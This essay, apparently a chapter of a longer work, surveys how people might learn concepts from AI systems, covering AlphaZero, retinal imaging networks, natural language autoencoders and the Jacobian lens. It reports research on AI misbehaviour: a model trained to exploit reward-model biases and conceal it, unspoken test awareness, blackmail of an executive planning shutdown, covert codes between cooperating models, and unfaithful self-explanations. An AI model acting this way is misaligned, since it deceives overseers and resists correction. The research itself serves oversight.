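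AlphaZero is a better stand-in for an unfamiliar mind than a language model, because no human writing shaped its concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can still be read from the network's activations. This partly supports Minsky's view that minds with separate origins arrive at some of the same ideas. But AlphaZero and human players share a board, rules and the aim of winning, far more than a person and a radar system have in common.

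### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge in AlphaZero that people lacked. To choose a move, AlphaZero first uses a neural network to estimate how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search then follows the promising moves further ahead and settles on a line of play. The method relies on comparing this line with recorded lines that the search explored but rated lower.

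Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of numbers, v, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The score should be at least as high all along the chosen line as along the rejected one:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations t steps into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same point in the rejected line. Many lists satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which tends to make most of them zero. Suppose a layer had three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the rejected one. The list (0, 1, 0) would then give scores of 5 and 3, and the concept would be whatever the second activation tracks. For plans that avoid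 something, such as losing a piece, the method reverses the inequality. Nobody has to know the concept beforehand, but the method will miss any concept that a weighted sum can't capture.

To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidates, but a lot of them were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

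One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They tried to rebuild each concept's list of numbers from the grandmasters' directions and from an equal number of AlphaZero's. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the better approximation for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

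"Novel" here therefore means that a sample of grandmaster games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, supplies the ingredients less well than AlphaZero's games do. A player might still have had the idea without it leaving much trace in the sample.

### What the grandmasters learned

All four players had been world champions of some kind. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, writing down their thoughts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

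| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

(The published table puts the fourth player's gain at 6 percentage points, but these counts give 9. The percentages in the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.)

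One puzzle shows how difficult the task was. The grandmaster developed White's bishop directly to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The apparently wasted move draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, trading nine points for six by the usual count, with no immediate checkmate to justify it. White is better after this trade, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

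A strong player can follow every step of that explanation, which uses only ordinary chess terms. It is much harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term purposes, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but they admit that this description may not fully capture it. The player who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. So people could understand AlphaZero's reasons for particular moves even though no one, including the researchers, could clearly explain the concept that was supposed to connect those moves.

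The players may have learned to play more like AlphaZero in general, for instance by considering moves that look unnatural, rather than learning the concept itself. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas routinely. The preprint describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another, which suggests that some of the difficulty was in trusting an idea rather than thinking of it.

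A control group would have helped to settle this, but the study describes one only for the student networks, not for the human players. Networks trained on a concept's positions improved much more on that concept than networks trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The concept-trained networks also improved more on the random positions, so the examples evidently taught them something wider than the concept. The examples could have done the same for people. A better experiment would teach half of the players concept A and the other half concept B, then test everyone on both. If each group improved mainly on its own concept, a general change of style could not explain the result.

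The sample is also very small. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Each test had only four puzzles per concept, so an easier set of final puzzles could produce a gain by itself. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the standard error calculated from their own counts is at least 0.3, because the results varied so much between concepts. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it is more likely than it would be if the standard error were 0.12. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

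### Cues in photographs of the eye

In medical imaging, unlike with AlphaZero, people can name what the network is detecting, but they don't know how it does so. Ophthalmologists can't normally tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In 2018 Poplin and colleagues reported a network that could, after training on about 1.8 million images. Its AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.97, which means that if it scored one man's eye and one woman's eye for maleness, the man's would get the higher score 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

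Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated this result. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues then reported a network that reached 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021).

Poplin and colleagues had made heat maps of the areas that most influenced their network. The maps highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of the images they examined, and the blood vessels in 71%. But a heat map shows only where the useful information is, so a doctor who knows that the network relies on the blood vessels still doesn't know what to look for in them.

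Another group began with features that doctors already measured, including the angles of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of about 0.78 for judging sex from a combination of these features in young adults. People can therefore find real differences without a network, though these may not be the ones the networks use.

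In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to distinguish male from female eyes, using 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. On new images from two collections, its AUC was 0.66 and 0.73. They then used a program to alter photographs so that the network became more confident that an eye was male or, in other versions, female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

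The researchers used the altered pictures only to generate hypotheses. They wrote down 14 specific ones, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches, and measured each feature in 100 photographs that hadn't been used in training. Nine of the differences held up, but only five of those held up again in 400 further photographs. A larger optic disc in men had been one of the clearest differences in the first set, but it disappeared in the second. Doctors taught from the altered pictures alone would have learned several things that weren't true.

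The surviving differences were all small. Men's eyes had more vessel branches and junctions, a greater total length of vessels, more vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina, and a darker area around the optic disc. Men averaged 349 junctions and women 333, but individuals of the same sex typically differed from their average by more than 50. If the counts follow a bell curve, someone who compared a man's eye with a woman's and always guessed that the one with more junctions was the man's would be right about 58% of the time.

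Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images. Before and after the lesson, everyone tried to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs, without being told whether they were right. The lesson took about 15 minutes. It explained the differences with illustrations and gave 50 practice pairs, with the correct answer after each.

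| Group | Before | During practice | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

This study also had no untrained group, but that matters less than in the chess study. Both groups began at the level of guessing, and repeating a test without feedback would give them little chance to improve. It is less clear what they learned. Combining the five cues perfectly would give only about 65% even if they were unrelated, and three of them measure much the same thing. The participants may have learned something more from the practice pairs that the lesson didn't put into words. The test pairs may also have been easier than average.

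The AUC measures how often a person or network chooses correctly between a man's eye and a woman's, so we can compare these scores directly with the networks'. People ended up scoring about the same as Delavari and colleagues' own network, though on different images. They still scored far below the 97% of the network trained on 1.8 million photographs, so people have not yet been taught most of what that network had learned.

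People needed no new concept for what they did learn. "More branches" and "darker" are ordinary descriptions that turned out to matter. The turbine AI's G would be similar if it measured a crack in the shaft.

### A cue that nobody could point to

Researchers have had less success with X-rays. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do. The researchers tested several possible explanations, including body mass index, breast density and differences in disease, but none accounted for the result. The networks still did well when the images were filtered so heavily that a person could no longer tell they were X-rays.

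This makes the method that worked for eyes hard to apply. Delavari and colleagues could form hypotheses because the altered photographs showed visible features in particular places. When a signal remains after heavy filtering and doesn't belong to any one part of the image, researchers have no similar features to examine.

In 2024 William Lotter found that the way staff take and process chest X-rays influences the networks' predictions. Part of the cue may therefore come from the equipment and its settings rather than the body, in which case a doctor searching for an anatomical difference would be looking for the wrong thing. Knowing the label didn't tell people what distinction the networks were drawing.

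### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues think that familiar labels can make this kind of mistake more likely. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. Most research on the inside of networks looks for concepts in the overlap, and because researchers hope to find them, they tend to accept a loose match. In 2017, for example, OpenAI found a single activation that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would call what it tracks "sentiment-M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

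A useful new word also has to be neither too detailed nor too vague. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and a word as broad as "thing" would convey very little information. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about explanations of networks. A list of every calculation is too detailed to help, as Lucie discovered at the bank, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too general to predict a move.

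A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, so the researchers introduce a new word by adding a list for it. They then use pairs of responses to the same request, one of which fits the word's intended meaning better. Training adjusts the new list until the model favours the better response when given the word. The rest of the model does not change, so the word can be used in sentences alongside ordinary words.

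Hewitt and colleagues trained one word for a human concept of length and another for variety, and the model then followed requests about the length of its answers and gave more varied ones. Those two words were used to teach the model human concepts. A third word, "good-M", stands for the model's own standard of a good response, which people can try to learn by asking for good-M answers and studying them. This is closer to learning a machine's goal than anything in the chess or eye experiments, where people had set the goal. But a person has learned the word only if they can predict which new answers the model would rate highly.

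A follow-up from later in 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to define such words, then tested each definition by putting it into a request in place of the new word and checking whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed. The models also offered some synonyms that had the right effect on their behaviour but seemed to people unrelated to the concept. A word can therefore work as an instruction to a machine even though its ordinary meaning misleads people about what the machine is responding to.

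Hewitt and colleagues cite the grandmasters as evidence that people can learn alien concepts. If so, the concepts were alien only in that people would probably not have thought of them, since the players could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. The chess study also used no new words, and the grandmasters worked directly from examples. A name such as "gloobish" would have let them discuss the concept but would not have helped them find the next move. In Cappelen and Dever's terms, the name alone gives deference, while practice might lead to integration.

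### What made the teaching work

In both experiments with people, the learner could see the same input that the machine received. A grandmaster sees the whole position given to AlphaZero, and a doctor sees the photograph given to the network. Neither study shows that people could learn a distinction from a sensor whose readings they can't perceive, although a display that turned vibrations into pictures would make a similar lesson possible.

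The learners also got feedback. In the eye study, they saw the correct answer after every practice pair, and they scored higher during practice than after the feedback stopped. The grandmasters saw no answers until the second phase, when they were shown whole lines of play that made the purpose of each move clear. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it would reply. Players could then find out why a tempting alternative fails, which would make the teaching more like a conversation than a set of worked answers.

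Expertise seems to matter more when nobody can tell the learner what to look for. Schut and colleagues chose champions because they thought only people at the limit of human knowledge would be close enough to AlphaZero's ideas to learn them, though they didn't test weaker players. In the eye study, years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with an earlier study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to take long experience. The hard part was finding a simple distinguishing feature. Once researchers had found one and explained it, beginners did about as well as professionals.

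Concepts with no simple feature to find might take people much longer to learn. A few worked examples can be enough to teach a chess idea, and 50 pairs of photographs can be enough to teach a handful of visible cues. But if the best retinal networks get their accuracy from thousands of faint cues, a person might need training closer to the networks' own. Looking at 1.8 million photographs for ten seconds each would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of full-time work, which is less than some professions require. Even then, the person might be able to sort the photographs accurately without knowing how they did it.

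## Attempts to translate a model's internal states into words

The retinal networks can't explain how they sort photographs either, because they only produce a score. Language models can write, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two methods that use this ability to put a model's activations into words.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Nobody has a list of activations with their correct meanings, so researchers can't train a translator by comparing its answers with correct ones. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

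A *natural language autoencoder* uses three copies of the same language model. The *target* is the model under study, and training leaves it unchanged. The *verbaliser* receives one activation from the target and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The *reconstructor* receives only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, which should match the original activation.

Training has two stages:

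1. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because a language model normally receives words as input and has never had to read an activation from its own later layers. The researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 many passages that broke off partway, and asked it to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
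2. The verbaliser then describes new activations without any summaries to copy. The reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from the description. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its errors smaller still. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's language from drifting too far.

The researchers score the result by the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

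FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always output the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activations' squared distance from the mean averaged 10 and the reconstructor's squared error averaged 3, the score would be 0.7. After the first stage of training, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

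### Why the remainder is not untranslatable thought

The score doesn't show that between 20% and 40% of what goes on in Claude can't be put into English. It was still rising when training stopped, by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of training steps. The descriptions also had to be shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and longer ones could have held more. Some of the error presumably comes from the reconstructor, which may fail to use information in the description.

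Variance is also a poor measure of importance. It records how much the numbers differ from one activation to another, whether or not those differences affect what the model does. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower score than those for two smaller models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. (The models differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

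The variance that the descriptions do explain is just as hard to interpret. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target, so if a description quotes a line of the original text, the reconstructor can compute much the same activation from that line as the target did. The rebuilt activation might include a distinction for which people have no concept, and nobody reading the description would notice it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes quote the original text, although most of their content is not quotation. A high score therefore shows that another copy of Claude can recover the activation from the words, but not that a person can understand it.

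Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model holds some information in a form it can't put into words. A model secretly trained to misbehave in response to a certain trigger may be unable to describe that trigger, even though other tools can detect it. But such a trigger could be an ordinary phrase, which people would easily understand once they found it.

### Testing the descriptions

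One way to test a translation is to change the words and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. Its second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit's. The verbaliser's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, as if the model had chosen its rhyme in advance.

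The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several words or layers, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it inaccurately.

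Even the successful edits might simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere, since the edited description contained that word. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number and gave it a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to its activations. The description therefore seems to have captured part of the model's reason for its answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

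The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

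Descriptions of a model's internal states are harder to confirm when they concern something the model never writes about. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects a scenario is a safety test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to detect such suspicions when it didn't write them down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in 16% of cases, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary conversations the figure was below 1%. The researchers had no other record of these suspicions to compare with the descriptions, so they checked whether the figures moved in the expected direction. When they rewrote eleven tests to look more like everyday requests, the figure fell or stayed the same in every one. They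 treat the percentages as useful for comparing situations but not as estimates of how strongly the model expects a test.

The most demanding trial was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the programs that score AI answers during training. They had then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the programs supposedly gave those recipes higher scores. An automated investigator had to find the single motive behind the model's behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other tools for examining the model.

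This is a real advantage, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The result also depended on the layer used to train the autoencoders, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the scoring programs. The researchers had planted the motive with English documents, so an English description of it was bound to exist. The game therefore can't show whether the same tool would find a goal that nobody had ever put into words.

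### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. The one for the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to sort such statements and check them against the original text. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and even the false ones were usually related to the subject. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

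With more training, the reconstruction score rose but the rate of false statements stayed roughly level. The reconstructor might eventually help filter out false statements, because deleting a true statement from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But the difference was too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

All these checks concern statements about text the model had read, which a person can compare with the text itself. People most need statements about what the model was planning or inferring, but there is no original text to check those against. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it could produce a plausible plan that the activation doesn't contain. Its initial training may encourage this, because it used summaries of what Opus 4.5 guessed a model would be thinking.

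### A code between the two copies

The verbaliser and the reconstructor are trained together, and the reconstruction score doesn't require their words to have the usual meanings. They could come to use "carrot" for a past-tense verb and "cheese" for a present-tense one. Their score might improve, but anyone reading the descriptions would think they were about food. As with the two reporters in the SmartVault, training doesn't favour an honest description over a misleading one that gets the same score.

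Something similar happened in an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, in which programs that had learned to communicate in human language drifted away from it when further training rewarded them only for completing a task. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs, which skipped the stage with the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the score kept rising. Readers can at least see that garbled text is a problem, but they would have no such warning if a code were hidden in fluent English.

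To check the descriptions for a code, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. These changes should have broken any code that relied on particular words or their order, and the score should have dropped sharply. The score dropped only a little, and the drop didn't grow as training went on. Two heavier rewrites, which removed contradictions or shortened the text to two or three sentences, lowered the score much more, but they also removed information, so the larger drop isn't clear evidence of a code. Overall, the researchers found little sign of a code, though they think enough training would probably produce one.

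Translation into French would not reveal a code that used whole ideas as its symbols. The false statements give a harmless hint of such a code, because deleting one that was related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The chronicle that the verbaliser invented may have indicated to the reconstructor that the passage was about Korean court history. A human reader could pick up the same theme, so little is lost here. But the two copies can evidently use a sentence that is false in English, and a person who took it literally would be misled.

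### Words that a model is ready to say

The second method doesn't use a translator that could invent things. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured which words each part of an activation tends to make the model say. They call their tool the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of how small changes in one set of numbers affect another set. It works as follows:

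1. Take an activation at a given layer and calculate how a slight change in each of its numbers would alter the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points.
2. Average the resulting tables over a thousand varied texts. This removes effects that depend on one particular context and leaves the general tendencies.
3. Multiply any new activation by the average table, and use the model's normal last step to turn the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

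If h is the activation at a layer, J is the average table for that layer, and W is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into word scores, then (leaving out a rescaling step)

scores = W × J × h

The words with the highest scores are those the model is ready to output, whether or not it ever does. For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

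Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for everything that can be built by adding together a few of these word patterns, usually no more than 25. J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity in any layer. Even when they isolated the model's representation of a single concept, a median of only 6–7% of its variance lay in J-space.

The J-space part accounts for only about 7% of the variance in the model's representation, but it has a large effect on what the model reports. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another item, the new item was among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation with the same strength did this in only 5% of trials. A component's share of the variance therefore doesn't show how much it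 contributes to the model's thinking.

To find out what depends on J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest word patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to write. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, judge whether a review was favourable and find an answer in a passage. But under the strongest version of this intervention, it did much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. On questions with a hidden step, like the one about the spider, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Its performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

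### What a model can report, and what it uses

An internal pattern can affect what a model says about a text without affecting how it continues the text. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Someone questioning the model about the passage would have received consistent answers that didn't reflect how it chose its next words when continuing the text.

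People can also describe only part of their own thinking. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare J-space with the "global workspace" in their own theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, most of the brain's work goes on in specialised processes that we can't observe in ourselves, and we become conscious of a piece of information when the brain makes it available to all of them. The usual sign of this is that we can put the information into words. Dehaene and Naccache note that human introspection is largely restricted to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often make up explanations for the rest. They suspect that J-space has the same weakness, since earlier work found that a model's explanation of how it added two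 numbers bore little relation to the method it had used.

Most of a model's activity lies outside J-space, but that is not in itself a barrier to communication. People understand one another even though they can't describe how they recognise a face or keep their balance. The activity outside J-space would be a barrier if it contained the model's reasons and goals.

In at least one case, a reason for the model's behaviour did show up in J-space. The researchers placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. Recognising the story as artificial was evidently one reason for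 its restraint, but not the main one, since it still did not attempt blackmail in most trials. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all such reasoning passes through J-space, and they warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass it.

J-space is less useful for learning what an experience is like. When the researchers suppressed part of it, Claude models wrote in a flatter, more mechanical way about both their own experience and the feelings of an imaginary person waiting for bad news. The effect therefore applies to how the models write about experience in general and doesn't show whether their descriptions of themselves refer to anything. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness reach a similar conclusion in the same collection of commentaries. They call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internal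 workings of language models, but remain very uncertain whether these models have any experience.

J-space excludes some ordinary human concepts, so a concept outside it isn't necessarily alien. When the model breaks lines of text at a regular width, it has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appear in the lens. The numbers do appear when someone asks it how long a line is. The character count is a human concept in both cases, and the only difference is whether the model is ready to say it. Most of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found outside J-space concerned grammar and similar bookkeeping. The lens also misses any concept whose name takes more than one token, however familiar it is.

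### The case for indescribable concepts

Both methods can only produce words. If an activation represented something people had no concept for, the verbaliser would still write a few paragraphs of English about it, and the lens would still rank the vocabulary. Pierucci and colleagues share Hewitt and colleagues' view that researchers mostly look inside models for concepts they already have, such as deception or refusal. Even when a method doesn't start from such a concept, researchers tend to judge its results by whether they fit a human label.

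They compare the situation to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens in such a large universe. Perhaps models seem to contain only familiar concepts because researchers have looked only for those. Natural language autoencoders partly avoid this problem because researchers don't have to choose a question in advance. For example, researchers probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether Claude took an English speaker for a Russian. But the autoencoders' output still has to be in English.

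Pierucci and colleagues use the term *xeno-representation* for a distinction that a model uses and for which people have no adequate concept. To show that there is room for such things, they give a counting argument:

1. Treat a network's activations as able to take infinitely many values, so that the network has infinitely many possible internal states.
2. Any set of these states counts as a property, namely the property of being in one of them. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that the sets are then too numerous to put in a numbered list, even an endless one.
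3. Finite descriptions can go in such a list, starting with the shortest and putting those of equal length in alphabetical order.
4. So there are more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description at all.

Real networks store their numbers with limited precision and have finitely many states, so each property can be described, if only by listing the states it covers. Most of these lists would be impractically long. A row of ten light switches has 1,024 possible settings, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or about 10³⁰⁸. There are only about 10¹⁴³ texts of up to 100 characters using 26 letters and a space, so almost none of these properties could have a description that short.

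But light switches don't have alien concepts, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that most such properties play no part in how a network works. They also accept that only experiments can show whether any of the network's representations lie beyond human concepts.

The infinite version of the argument is even less relevant to real systems. A trained network is a finite computer file, so any distinction it computes has at least one finite description, made up of the relevant part of the file and the instruction to run it. That description might be as useless to a person as a printout of G's ten thousand frequencies. Communication depends on whether there is a shorter description that uses ideas people have or could learn, which we can't determine by counting.

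### How to recognise a xeno-representation

Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from the model's side and leave the question of meaning until last. A candidate should have three properties:

- Researchers can find the same internal structure again and again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing the structure alters the model's computation or behaviour in a specific and repeatable way, which random changes of the same size do not.
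- The available methods for describing it in human terms give weak or inconsistent results, even though the structure itself is stable.

They add that researchers should pick candidates using one set of data and test them on another. Anyone who looks through enough structures and kinds of behaviour will find some striking matches by luck.

Researchers already apply the first two criteria to familiar concepts. The third is much harder to interpret, because a failure to describe something may only mean that nobody has found the right description yet. The cues that retinal networks use might have seemed to meet the third criterion until researchers noticed that men's eyes have slightly more branches in their blood vessels. A structure would stop counting as a xeno-representation once someone described it, and no experiment could establish that it will never be described.

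Pierucci and colleagues offer only hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids its expected ending, an exception that changes the meaning of a law and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call this "overturned expectation", but the model could be using a more exact distinction. They also imagine moving a model's activations gradually from "love" to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Activations are lists of numbers, so a halfway point always exists, but they recognise that it is of no interest unless the model uses it for something.

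Pierucci and colleagues write that others' searches have so far yielded "almost exclusively inhabitants that look conceptually familiar to us". Neither the variance that the autoencoders fail to explain nor the activity outside J-space counts as the discovery of an unfamiliar concept, because each is only what remains after a measurement. To make such a discovery, a researcher would have to isolate a stable structure within that remainder, show that the model uses it, and then fail to describe it. The lack of examples is modest evidence that language models rely mainly on concepts people can understand, but it would be stronger if many researchers had searched in the way Pierucci and colleagues suggest.

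Their approach also has the advantage of not needing a model that can write. The power station's AI has only received vibrations and short commands, so a copy of it could not serve as a verbaliser. Engineers could connect it to a separate language model, but the first stage of training would require summaries of what the vibrations meant, which is what they are trying to find out. The Jacobian lens would show only which of its few messages the AI was ready to send.

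The engineers could still look for a pattern in the AI's activations that rises and falls with G, and check whether suppressing it stops the warnings. They could then ask several people to study the cases in which the pattern is strong, describe what those cases have in common, and use their descriptions to predict which new cases will show it. If one description, such as "two parts of the shaft are slipping out of step", predicted nearly all of them, G would be a human concept. If every description failed on new cases but the pattern kept predicting breakdowns, it would be a candidate for a xeno-representation, and the engineers would know when it was present and what it did without knowing what it meant.

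## What AI systems in use say about their reasons and goals

If the monitoring AI wrote English, the engineers could ask it why it had sent a warning. People ask language models for their reasons every day and usually get a fluent answer. But that answer may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not match the process that produced the behaviour.

Suppose the AI answers that the shaft was vibrating too much, when it had really acted on G. It may have had no English word for G and used the nearest one. It may have been unable to tell what made it send the warning, and so given the kind of explanation engineers usually give. Or it may have been able to report G but unwilling to. Inventing a word for G would solve the problem only in the first case.

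### A school method that the model did not use

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from millions of *features*, which are patterns that often respond to one recognisable thing, and tracked which features influenced which others.

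The model ran two calculations side by side. One was rough, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, which meant the sum had to end in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced how the model computed 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method it described.

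A child could understand "roughly 92" and "ends in 5", so missing concepts don't explain why the model's account of its addition differs from how it added. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights, which came with no description of the method. In Wittgenstein's terms, the model gave a reason but didn't report the cause. Carrying the 1 does justify the answer 95, so a pupil could use the explanation to check the sum, but it would mislead someone trying to predict the model's mistakes.

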